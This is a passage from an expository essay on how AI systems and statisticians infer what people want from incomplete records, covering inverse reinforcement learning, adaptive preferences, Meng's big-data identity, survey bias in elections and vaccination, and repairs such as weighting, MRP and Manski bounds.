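Many acts make sense only as part of a plan, and a record may contain too little of the plan to show what it was for. In a simple example from *Data for IRL*, an agent walks to one corner of a room to pick up a key, then to another corner, where it opens a chest with the key. If the data don't record whether the agent is holding the key, the first walk appears to have no purpose, so maximum entropy IRL, a common method, infers that something along the path itself is rewarding. *Data for IRL* notes that a related method, maximum causal entropy IRL, does much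 better in this case but doesn't solve the general problem of missing features.

Phone location data could also lack this context. Someone who travels to a district office for an identity card, and later uses it to open a bank account, may appear to have made the trip for pleasure.

The data may also stop too soon. In another example from *Data for IRL*, a system sees only the first part of an agent's path, and the reward the agent is heading for could be in any of six places.

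Steinhardt and Evans think the context of an act will often be missing, because brief records of many people are easier to collect than long records of one person. Suppose polls show a candidate's support rising by 2 points. 2% of voters could have switched to her, or 6% could have switched to her while 4% switched away. If each poll questions different voters, we can't tell which happened. Similarly, two farmers who do different things on the same day may have different aims or be at different stages of the same plan.

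Companies such as Google and Facebook follow individuals for years, but mostly online. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student who reads course notes and Wikipedia every day, passes an exam in a hall and gets an internship as a result. The reading is likely to be in the logs, but the exam and the job may not be. If the exam is missing, so is the context that explains the reading, and a system could conclude that the student reads about thermodynamics for fun.

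Testing how well a system predicts behaviour can fail to catch such errors. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A system that assumes the person likes boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time. A system that identifies the goal but gets the details slightly wrong may score lower, so choosing the system with the best predictions would select the wrong one. The mistake appears only when circumstances change, for example when a shortcut to the goal becomes available and the person takes it at once.

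The details of a person's behaviour might reveal their plan, since people who study for an exam concentrate on what is likely to be on it. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they point out that earlier language models that treated a sentence as a string of words had predicted better than models built around grammar. This analogy now seems a weaker reason for pessimism, because modern language models also have no built-in grammar, yet they seem to have learned a good deal of it from prediction alone. However, they learned from enormous numbers of complete sentences, and complete records of people's plans are scarce.

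### Correcting for comparisons that go unseen

If records show some choices more often than others, one repair is to give the rarely seen ones more weight. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) does this for comparisons between products. A customer can reveal a preference between two wines only if she came across both, so popular wines appear in too many comparisons and obscure ones in too few. A system may then confuse what people see with what they like.

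Their method estimates the chance that a customer considers each of two products, multiplies those chances to get the probability of observing a comparison between them, and weights the comparison by the inverse of that probability. If half of customers consider Bordeaux and a tenth consider wines from Marlborough in New Zealand, there is a 5% chance of observing a comparison between them, so each one in the data counts as 20.

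Chen and colleagues tried the method on 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online wine shop in Taiwan. The model's ten recommendations for each customer included an average of 9.1% of the new categories that the customer later bought, compared with 7.6% for a list of the most popular wines. The improvement is modest, and it's unclear whether the weighting contributed to it, because none of the comparisons isolates the weighting from the rest of the model.

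In building their data, Chen and colleagues also assume that a customer prefers one category to another if she bought from the first and never from the second, but she may never have seen the second. The same rule determines which comparisons count as visible, so the estimated chance of seeing a wine partly reflects how much people like it, which is what the method was supposed to remove.

The weighting also can't recover a comparison that had no chance of appearing. If nobody in a district has ever lived near a clinic, the probability of having a nearby clinic as an option is zero and its inverse is undefined. To estimate whether people there would use one, the system would have to extrapolate from other districts or from a model of how distance affects choices. Chen and colleagues also assume that the chance of seeing a product depends only on the product. That may be tolerable for a website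 that shows everyone similar pages, but a person's choice of clinics depends largely on where she lives and what she can afford.

### Learning more by intervening

A system that can change people's circumstances and see how they respond may learn things that no archive contains. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when such intervention is necessary. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail and gradually learns which is best. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes, and tries to determine whether the user is seeing the outcomes accurately.

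They first consider a fixed bias. The user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it appears to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

If a treatment works 80% of the time, but a patient notices only half of its successes and never imagines one (u = 0.5, v = 0), it seems to her to work 40% of the time. She will make the same choices as a patient who perceives outcomes accurately and whose treatment works 40% of the time, provided that the second patient's other options are rescaled in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that the choices of two such people have exactly the same probabilities, however long the record. In their simulations, statistical classifiers did no better than chance (50% accuracy) at telling the two apart. The difference matters in practice because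 the first patient needs better information, while the second needs a better treatment.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect. A user with this bias discounts an option's failures, and the more she already trusts the option, the more she discounts them. The observer can test for this by making a trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In simulation, the two types' behaviour became 90% distinct (where 100% means no overlap) after 16 rounds if the observer could dictate what the user chose, and after 27 rounds if the observer had to wait for her to choose the option herself.

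Forced failures cannot expose the bias of the patient above, because she already sees failures accurately. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work when v is above zero, and whether watching choices alone could ever reveal confirmation bias. They tested the method on simulated users and a small language model, not on people. They acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would drive most real users away, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

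Making treatments fail in order to study a patient would be unacceptable, but there are better ways to learn why the villager stayed away from the clinic. A month of free buses would help show whether the reason was distance or dislike, and showing her the clinic's stock of medicine would test whether she had been mistaken about it and stayed away for that reason. Both might benefit her even if nobody learned anything. They also require someone to go to the village, which a system trained only on existing records cannot do.

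### When wants adapt to what is available

Even if a system gets all of this right, including the villager's options, beliefs and plans, it could still find that she wants very little, because she has stopped wanting what she doesn't expect to get. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. The best-known treatment of the idea is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this unchosen change from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. He asked why a theory of justice should aim to satisfy wants that deprivation has shaped without the person choosing it.

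In the clinic example, suppose that care was once worth 1.8 to the villager, and that after years of going without, it is now worth −0.2. The journey lowers the value of a visit by 4, so she goes about 1.5% of the time. A system that knows the effect of the journey will correctly infer −0.2 and predict that she would use a clinic next door 45% of the time. That would be right on the day the clinic opened, but if her old wish for care returned as she got used to having a doctor nearby, her use would climb to 86%. The system could not have known from her earlier behaviour whether that would happen.

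Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction and desire are both poor measures of how well deprived people are doing. He cited a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in which nearly half of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were generally worse off. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not seem to consider their conditions unhealthy before a government programme reached them.

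Sen's evidence concerns what people said about their health rather than what they wanted. Some of the widows may have known they were ill but thought it improper to complain. The philosopher H. E. Baber (2007) objected more broadly that many supposed adaptive preferences are ordinary preferences of people making the best of bad options, who would take something better if they could get it. On this view, the villager wants care as much as ever, and the mistake is the earlier one of misjudging which options she had. Baber is probably right about many cases, but we could rarely tell which ones from records of behaviour alone.

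The main reply to Elster, Sen and Nussbaum is that overriding what people say they want is paternalistic. An outsider who decides that a woman's stated wishes are not her real ones can then justify ignoring them, and other people have long told poor women in particular what they really want. A machine that made the same judgment could override the wishes of millions of people at once. It would also have no obvious way to discover that it was wrong, since it could dismiss every complaint as a further symptom of adaptation.

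Steinhardt and Evans run into a version of this problem with Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. They think an AI assistant should avoid offering him cigarettes, and that this would not be paternalistic because Bob may not value smoking at all. But the theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour very well. They reject it because of what people know about addiction, and in doing so they make a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The assumption is plausible for nicotine, but much less so when an assistant applies it to a villager's religion or her decision to have a sixth child.

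Nussbaum's answer was that governments should guarantee people certain opportunities and leave them free not to use them, so that someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast. For the villager, this would mean building the clinic and letting her decide whether to go. That respects her refusal, and her later visits would show whether her wants had adapted. This approach helps less when there is money for only a clinic or a road. If the villagers ask for the road, someone still has to decide whether to take them at their word.

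## Why a very large record can still misstate what a population wants

Even a system that knew exactly what each person in its records wants could be wrong about the population, because people outside the records may want something else. The size of the error depends on what share of people are missing and how much they differ from the rest, and hardly at all on the number of records.

### Closing the public offices

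A government is considering a policy that would replace its staffed public offices with an online service. It knows what 76% of the population want (about the share of the world's people who are online), and 60% of these people favour the policy. Of the other 24%, only 30% favour it, perhaps because many of them couldn't use the service. True support is therefore

$$0.76 \times 60\% + 0.24 \times 30\% = 52.8\%$$

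and the record overstates it by 7.2 points. A quicker way to get the same error is to multiply the share of people who are missing by the difference between the two groups, which gives 0.24 × 30 = 7.2.

Here a majority favours the policy with or without the unrecorded people. But if fewer than about 18% of them favoured it, most of the population would oppose it, and the record would still show 60% in favour.

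### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that an error of this kind is always the product of three factors:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The error is the average of G among the n recorded people minus its average among all N people, and f is the coverage, n/N. In the example, G is 1 for someone who favours the policy and 0 for anyone else, so these averages are 60% and 52.8%. R is 1 for a recorded person and 0 for an unrecorded one.

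To derive the identity, note that the average among recorded people equals the average of R × G over the whole population, divided by f. Subtracting the population average, Ḡ, gives

$$\frac{\overline{RG}}{f} - \bar G = \frac{\overline{RG} - f\,\bar G}{f} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)), and dividing this by f gives √((1−f)/f). The derivation uses only algebra, so the identity holds however the records came about.

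The first factor, the data defect correlation ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being recorded and favouring the policy. It is zero if recorded and unrecorded people are equally likely to favour the policy, and positive if supporters are more likely than others to be recorded.

The second factor depends only on coverage. It is 0 when the record covers everyone, 1 when it covers half the population and about 10 when it covers 1%.

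The third factor, σ, is the spread of opinion. For a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 0.5, when people are evenly split. It is zero when they all agree, in which case a single record would be enough.

For the public offices, the second factor is 0.562 and the third is 0.499, so the correlation must be 0.072 / (0.562 × 0.499) ≈ 0.26.

Meng also works out how large a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well. In such a sample everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone selected answers. To a close approximation, the equivalent size is

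$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{0.76}{0.24} \times \frac{1}{0.257^2} \approx 48$$

The government could have asked 48 people chosen at random and expected an error of about the same size. With support among recorded people fixed at 60%, the table shows how the answer changes with the views of the unrecorded people.

| Support among unrecorded people | True support | Error | Correlation | Equivalent random sample |
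|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60.0% | 0 points | 0 | The whole population |
| 55% | 58.8% | 1.2 points | 0.04 | About 1,700 |
| 45% | 56.4% | 3.6 points | 0.13 | About 190 |
| 30% | 52.8% | 7.2 points | 0.26 | About 48 |
| 10% | 48.0% | 12.0 points | 0.43 | About 17 |

### Why more records don't help

In the identity, the error depends on the coverage f but not on the number of records. If the recorded people click and post twice as much next year, f and ρ stay the same, so the error does too. A country a thousand times larger, with the same coverage and the same difference between the groups, would also have an error of 7.2 points.

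Random samples are different because people's opinions don't affect their chance of selection. Any correlation between opinion and selection is then due to chance, and is typically about 1/√N, where N is the population size, or 0.0001 in a country of 100 million. This exactly offsets the effect of a larger population, so a survey of 1,000 people works about as well in India as in Belgium. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that other ways of collecting data have no such guarantee.

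Extra records do make an analyst more confident. The usual margin of error assumes a random sample and shrinks with the square root of the sample's size. With 76 million records from a country of 100 million, the margin would be about a hundredth of a percentage point, while the real error was 7.2 points. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

Whether higher coverage reduces the error depends on who joins. Suppose coverage rises from 76% to 88%. If 30% of the newcomers favour the online service, the same share as among everyone previously missing, the record will show 55.9% support and the error will fall to 3.1 points. But the first people to get connected may be the ones who like doing things online. If 60% of the newcomers favour the service, they include all of the previously missing group's supporters, so everyone still missing must oppose it. The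 record will still show 60%, and the error will still be 7.2 points, even though half as many people are missing.

A large record can still be more accurate than a small survey. Meng compares a survey that contacts 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of those people with an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The second factor is about 26 times as large for the survey, so the administrative dataset will be more accurate unless its correlation is more than 26 times as large as the survey's. If the administrative dataset covered only 50% of the population, that threshold would fall to 13.

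The same arithmetic applies to the unrecorded parts of a person's life if we count choices instead of people. Suppose a fifth of a woman's choices leave a payment record, and she puts money first in 70% of those but only 20% of the rest. She then puts money first in 30% of all her choices. The record overstates this by 40 points, and collecting twenty years of payments would not reduce the error.

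Missing context is a separate problem, because the identity covers only mistakes about who or what is in the record and assumes that the recorded values are right. If some people ticked "I agree" only because the form wouldn't let them continue otherwise, fewer than 60% of recorded people favour the policy, and this error is in addition to the one the identity covers.

### The 2016 election

Nobody can calculate the data defect correlation from the record alone, since everyone in a record has R = 1. The calculation also requires an independent count of the whole population, which an election provides. Meng compared the 2016 results in each state with raw answers from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey of Americans. The comparison used the 35,829 respondents whom public files confirmed as voters. The average correlation was about −0.0045 for voting for Donald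 Trump, which Meng rounds to −0.005. For Hillary Clinton it was −0.0002, too small to distinguish from zero.

A correlation of −0.005 sounds negligible. But Meng guesses that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign, taken together, reached at most 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. At that coverage, and with voters evenly split, the correlation would be −0.005 if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered. The polls would then put his support at 47.5% instead of 50%. The equivalent random sample is

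$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{0.005^2} \approx 404$$

people. In other words, Meng, in *Big Data and Small Surveys*, has the equivalent of 2,300 separate polls of 1,000 people doing no better than one good poll of about 400. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, because the coverage is a guess and the correlation comes from a single survey before any weighting.

The evidence that Trump's supporters were less likely to answer the survey is stronger. If the correlation between answering and supporting a candidate is the same in every state, the survey's error divided by the typical error of a random sample of the same size should grow with the square root of the state's population. With both on logarithmic scales, this is a slope of 0.5. Across the states, Meng found a slope of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). Random sampling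 error alone would have given a slope near zero for both.

The same sample therefore misstated Trump's support but measured Clinton's much more accurately. Meng stresses that data quality always depends on the question being asked. A record of a society could be accurate about what people want from schools and badly wrong about what they want from public offices.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with 60,000 respondents to the same survey. The organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but the correlation for Trump was still −0.0030 among confirmed voters. Using all respondents, Chooi calculates that the 4,222 people in Texas were as informative as a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as a random sample of 17.

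The correlation had changed so little that Chooi could use the 2016 average to correct the 2024 answers, which cut the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. The correction would work less well if people's willingness to answer changed. It also requires an earlier election on much the same question, and most of what people value is never put to a vote.

### Vaccination surveys in 2021

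*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, Nature, 2021) is the clearest test of large surveys against a known answer. It compares three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Answers | How it recruited people | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
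| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations in the news feeds of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | Letters to a random sample of addresses | 4.2 points |

Both large surveys greatly overestimated how many people had been vaccinated, even after their organisers weighted the answers. In April, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official count may also contain errors, but even if it was off by 5%, the two large surveys were still at least 14 and 11 percentage points too high. The Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider margins of error, which included the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves.

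Ipsos gives a tablet and internet access to people on its panel who have neither. In one wave in March, only 21 of the 995 people sampled were in this group, yet leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted that wave by age and gender alone, much as Delphi–Facebook did. With that weighting, the Ipsos survey overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook was 11 points too high. So most of the difference probably came from how the surveys found people, and only a little from the weighting or the tablets. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure, so a small sample did not guarantee accuracy either.

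Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, ran the same test in India, where 40% of adults were active Facebook users and about three quarters of those users were men. The Facebook survey had about 25,000 respondents in a typical week, but it overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points, which made it about as accurate as a random sample of two people. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people overestimated vaccination by 16 points.

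The Facebook survey's data defect correlation was smaller in India than in the United States, at 0.0040 compared with 0.0079. The error was still larger in India because the survey reached a much smaller share of the population there, which made the second factor in Meng's identity 224 instead of 34. When a survey reaches only a small share of a population, even a weak link between people's answers and their chance of being recorded can cause a large error.

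Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook surveys were much better at measuring changes. In India the estimated weekly change in vaccination was typically off by 0.3 points, which is as accurate as a random sample of about 1,900. If the same people are missing every week, much of the error cancels when we subtract one week's estimate from another's. Bradley and colleagues nevertheless warn against relying on the large surveys for trends, and both are right, because small weekly errors add up. The American survey's weekly changes were typically off by 0.7 points, which comes to about 10 points over the fourteen weeks that Yang and colleagues studied.

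A biased record might therefore correctly show that support for an online service rose last month but be badly wrong about how many people support it. Vaccination is also an unusually easy case, because people know whether they have had an injection and governments count the doses, whereas there is no official count of how many people would rather talk to a clerk.

### Three reasons for missing data

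Whether a record can be corrected depends on why people are missing from it. Statisticians usually distinguish three cases, building on Donald Rubin's work from 1976.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of being missing has nothing to do with people's answers or anything else about them. This would be true if a faulty disk had wiped a random 24% of the government's records. The people left in the record would then have much the same views as the people whose records were lost.

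Statisticians confusingly call data "missing at random" if the chance of being missing depends only on things we know. Suppose 70% of younger people and 20% of older people favour the online service, whether or not they are in the record. If four fifths of recorded people are younger, but only one fifth of unrecorded people are, support will be 60% among recorded people and 30% among unrecorded people, as in the example. A government that knows everyone's age can remove the error by weighting the record by age. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes this situation as very rare in practice.

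Data are missing not at random if the chance of being recorded depends on the missing answer itself, even among people who look alike in the data. For example, two neighbours might both be 70 and have the same income. One is happy to fill in forms on a screen, so she goes online and is recorded. The other likes to deal with a clerk and stays offline. Their age, income and village would not show that they disagree.

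This third case applies whenever being offline is related to what people want in ways that the known data don't explain, even if what they want isn't the reason they are offline. A man who can't afford a phone may want staffed offices because an online service would be useless to him. People who want staffed offices are then less likely to be recorded than otherwise similar people who don't. The government in the example should expect this problem because it is using an online record to find out whether people want an online service.

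The missing people may differ from the recorded people only in age, or they may also disagree with recorded people of their own age. We cannot tell which from the record, because it contains the same people and the same 60% support in both cases. Weighting by age would correct the whole error in the first case but not in the second.

### When missing people do no harm

People missing from a record cause no error if, on average, they want the same thing as the people in it. They can be older, poorer and more rural, as long as these differences don't affect what they want on the question being studied. This may be true of many questions. For example, people who are offline probably want safe drinking water about as much as everyone else does, and a system that learned this from online records would be right about them.

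Near-agreement between recorded and unrecorded people is often enough. If 55% of the unrecorded people favour the online service, the error is only 1.2 points, which would rarely change a decision. Even an error of 7.2 points doesn't change the decision if the policy needs a simple majority, but it does if the policy needs 55% support.

It is hard to know whether people agree. A survey's accuracy on one question is weak evidence of its accuracy on another, as the figures for Trump and Clinton show. Bradley and colleagues argue that once a survey has proved unrepresentative on one question, researchers need a separate reason to trust it on the rest.

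A fairly small number of new answers could settle the matter for the public offices. If the government chose 200 of the unrecorded people at random and all of them answered, its estimate of that group's support would typically be off by about 3 points. Since the group is 24% of the population, the national estimate would typically be off by about 0.8 points instead of 7.2.

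## What weighting, modelling and bounds can repair

Finding 200 unrecorded people and getting answers from all of them is hard, so analysts usually try to repair the record they already have. Most repairs fill in the missing answers using an assumption about the missing people, so they are only as accurate as that assumption.

### Weighting by group

The most common repair is post-stratification. It divides the population into groups, takes the average answer of the recorded people in each group, and combines these averages according to the true sizes of the groups:

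$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat y_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

N_j is the number of people in group j, usually from a census, and ŷ_j is the average answer among the group's recorded members.

Suppose that half the population in the public-offices example is young and half is old. Of the young, 92% are online, and 70% of those favour replacing the offices with an online service. Of the old, 60% are online, and 45% of those favour it. Overall coverage is still 76%, and the record shows support of

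$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.92 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 0.60 \times 45\%}{0.76} \approx 60\%$$

Young people make up 61% of this record but only half the population. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers estimated support to 57.5%. True support is about 53%, so weighting removes just over a third of the error.

Weighting leaves the rest of the error because it gives each missing person the average answer of recorded people in the same group. Five in six of the missing people are old, so weighting by age amounts to assuming that about 49% of all missing people favour the policy, when only 30% do. The missing people make up 24% of the population, so this 19-point error raises the estimate by 4.6 points.

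Using more traits might help, but a trait is useful here only if it is related both to being online and to people's views, and if the government knows how many people have it. A census counts people by age and region, but not by whether they like dealing with a clerk. Each added trait also makes the groups smaller. Ten age bands, two sexes, thirty regions and five levels of education make 3,000 groups, and the average answer in a group with two recorded people is nearly worthless.

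### The Xbox poll

Multilevel regression with post-stratification is a way to handle very small groups. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, tried it on a poll that ran on the Xbox gaming platform for 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men were 93% of respondents but 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 were 65% of respondents but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

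Wang and colleagues divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which made 176,256 groups with an average of about two respondents each. They then estimated support for Barack Obama in every group with a model of roughly this form:

$$\text{log-odds of support} = \beta_0 + b_{\text{age}} + b_{\text{sex}} + b_{\text{state}} + b_{\text{party}} + \dots$$

Each age band, state and other category has its own number b. The model pulls each b towards zero unless the data strongly support a value further away, so a handful of odd answers from Wyoming has little effect. The estimate for a group with few respondents, such as older women in Ohio, then draws on the model's estimates for older people, women and Ohioans in general. The last step is ordinary post-stratification, with group sizes from the 2008 exit polls.

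On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share was off by 0.6 points nationally and by an average of 2.5 points across the states. For women aged 65 and over, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The study appeared after the election, but researchers could have made the same estimates at the time because the group sizes came from 2008. The estimates were less accurate for some groups, even large ones such as white moderates, for whom the estimate was 7 points too high.

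Adjusting for party and past vote probably accounted for much of the correction. Most people who voted for Obama in 2008 and called themselves Democrats would vote for him again, whether or not they owned an Xbox. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the same poll and found that most of the apparent swings in opinion during the campaign came from changes in which party's supporters were answering. Adjusting for age and sex alone would not have corrected for this.

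A government asking about its public offices has no equivalent of a past vote. Its record also includes only people who are online, which modelling cannot fix. The model could include a number b for being offline, but with no offline respondents there would be no data to estimate b from, and it would stay at zero. The model would therefore predict the same preferences for an offline woman of 70 as for an online woman of 70 with the same education and region.

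### Weighting by the chance of being recorded

Chen and colleagues used inverse probability weighting for comparisons between wines, and analysts can also apply it to people. An old person with a 60% chance of being recorded counts as 1.67 people. If the chance depends only on age, this method gives the same 57.5% as post-stratification. Its advantage is that an analyst can estimate the chance from many traits at once without dividing people into thousands of groups.

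The method gives the right answer if the chances of being recorded are right. Suppose 30% of the missing people in each age group favour the online service. Then old people who favour it have a 69% chance of being recorded, and other old people have a 54% chance. Counting each recorded supporter as 1.44 people and each of the others as 1.85 would give the true level of support among old people. But the government can't calculate these weights without knowing what the missing people want, and it knows only that 60% of old people are online.

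Weighting can't recover people who had no chance of being recorded, such as the inhabitants of a valley with no signal, just as it can't recover a comparison that had no chance of appearing. In practice the analyst leaves such people out, and the result describes only the people the record could have included. Weighting also works poorly for people with a very small chance of being recorded. If 1% of nomads are online, each one in the record counts as 100 nomads, so a few unusual ones could distort the estimate for all of them. Weighting recorded hours can't recover missing parts of life either, such as care work that never leaves a record.

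Brubaker, Kilic and Wollburg (2021), in *Representativeness of individual-level data in COVID-19 phone surveys*, tested this weighting on national phone surveys in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. The samples came from earlier face-to-face surveys, so the researchers could compare the people who answered the phone with adults in general. The respondents were older and better educated, and more of them were heads of households or married to one. Weighting by the estimated chance of being interviewed brought the results closer to those for all adults, but in most cases it did not remove the bias, and it made the estimates less precise. The comparison covered facts such as schooling and work, which are themselves among the traits that analysts weight by, so wants might be harder to correct.

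### Do offline people still differ after weighting?

If offline people want the same things as online people of the same age, education and region, weighting is enough. Researchers can test this with a survey that includes both. Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) used a panel of American adults. Most answered online, and those who couldn't or wouldn't do so usually answered by post. Pew weighted the whole panel to match the population on traits such as age, education, race and region. It then did the same with the online members alone and compared the two sets of results on 406 items.

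| Difference between online members and the whole panel | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 points | 353 |
| 3 points | 32 |
| 4 points | 12 |
| 5 points or more | 9 |

Leaving out the postal members made little difference to most results, including political preferences, but the nine largest differences all concerned the internet or digital technology. For example, the estimated share of Americans who went online every day was 82% using only the online members and 69% using the whole panel. A question about moving public offices online is similar to the questions on which weighting failed.

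The differences were larger within some groups. Among people aged 65 and over, the share who felt very safe walking in their neighbourhood after dark was 10 points higher for online members than for the whole panel, and the share interested in reading the Bible was 10 points lower. Among online members, Black Americans were slightly more likely than white Americans to have a job (65% against 61%), but in the whole panel they were less likely to (54% against 62%).

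Pew Research Center attributes the small overall differences partly to the fact that the postal members represented only about 18% of adults. If leaving out 18% of people changes a result by 2 points, they must differ from the weighted online members by about 11 points. In low-income countries 68% of people are offline, so leaving them out would cause an error of 7 or 8 points if the gap were the same. The gap could well be smaller there, because being offline is less unusual, but it could also be larger, and we can't tell which from the American results.

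The Dutch LISS panel gave offline households free equipment and an internet connection so they could take part. *Does it pay off to include non internet households* reports 545 such households in early 2010, in a panel of about 5,000. Toepoel and Hendriks (2016), in *The Impact of Non-Coverage in Web Surveys*, found that these households differed from the others in most background traits and in many of their answers, but were too few to change the overall results much. They still considered leaving these households out ethically and scientifically problematic.

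Eckman (2015), in *Does the inclusion of non-internet households in a web panel reduce coverage bias?*, repeated, without the offline households, five published studies that had used the Dutch panel. Many averages would have been biased, but few of the estimated relationships changed substantially. A system trained on such data might therefore learn correctly that support for an online service falls with age and still be wrong about the level of support. The employment figures from Pew show that estimated relationships can also be wrong.

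The most recent broad comparison, *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025), used face-to-face interviews in 28 European countries from 2010 to 2019. In 2019, average life satisfaction was 1.4% higher among internet users than in the whole population, and their average assessment of the national economy differed by only 0.8%. These gaps had narrowed since 2010 as the share of people online rose from 69% to 85%. The comparison did not correct for age or education, so weighting might reduce the gaps further.

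Gaia and colleagues also describe a less reassuring American study by Dutwin and Buskirk (2023). It compared internet users with offline people on 542 variables, and for 122 of these, one group's figure was at least double the other's. Although under 10% of Americans were offline, leaving them out would have biased more than 100 of these variables by at least 5%.

We learn little from this about what offline people in Africa or South Asia want. *Are we stepping into the future* finds that internet users have become more representative of the general population over the last decade, but that people who answer web surveys are still less representative than internet users. The Facebook survey that overestimated vaccination in India by 39 points could not reach people who were offline, and it also relied on those online who chose to answer.

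### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed a different approach: working out what the data imply without assuming anything about the missing people. In the example, 60% of the recorded 76% favour the online service. If no unrecorded person favours it, true support is 0.76 × 60% = 45.6%. If every unrecorded person does, it is 45.6% + 24% = 69.6%. True support must lie between these bounds if the recorded answers are accurate.

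For a yes-or-no question, the distance between the bounds equals the share of people who are missing. More clicks from the same 76% would not narrow it. Here the range includes 50%, so we cannot tell from the record alone whether most people favour the policy. But bounds can settle a question when recorded people largely agree. If 90% of them were in favour, true support would be at least 68.4%, even if everyone else were opposed.

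An assumption can narrow the range even if it doesn't give an exact figure. For example, the government might assume that unrecorded people are no keener on an online service than recorded people, which lowers the upper bound to 60%. If it assumes this separately for the young and the old, the upper bound falls to 57.5%. This is the post-stratified estimate, so that estimate is the most favourable case the assumption allows. The assumption could be false, because someone who has no connection yet but lives two days' walk from the nearest office might want an online service more than anybody.

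| What the government assumes or does | Range for true support |
|---|---|
| Assumes nothing | 45.6% to 69.6% |
| Assumes unrecorded people are no keener than recorded people | 45.6% to 60% |
| Assumes this within each age group | 45.6% to 57.5% |
| Assumes unrecorded people want the same as recorded people of their age | 57.5% exactly |
| Asks 200 unrecorded people chosen at random, of whom 30% are in favour | About 51% to 54% |

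Manski warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The fourth row has the most precise answer in the table, but it is wrong. The last row relies on random selection instead of an assumption about what people want, and its range is a 95% confidence interval. In a country of 100 million, each of the 200 people in that sample represents 120,000 others. Relying this heavily on so few answers is consistent with Meng's advice to give small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests when combining them with large, flawed ones.

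The narrow range in the last row requires everyone selected to answer. If only half do, and 30% of those favour the service, the government knows nothing about the other half, who represent 12% of the population. Without further assumptions, true support could be between 49.2% and 61.2%, before allowing for sampling error. To show majority support, the government would need answers from more than 61% of the people it selected. It would do better to spend money revisiting people who were out than selecting a larger sample.

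### Learning each person's preferences

The repairs so far estimate a total or an average. A personalised AI system instead tries to learn a reward function for each user, and it saves effort by using what users have in common. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies when this works, using a model in which the value of answer a to user i, in response to request x, is

$$R_i(x,a) = \lambda_{i1}\,\phi_1(x,a) + \dots + \lambda_{iJ}\,\phi_J(x,a)$$

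The φ's are features of an answer, such as how quickly it solves the problem or whether it offers a conversation with a human. They are the same for everyone, but the system has to discover them. The λ's measure how much user i cares about each feature. Users choose between answers according to the softmax model.

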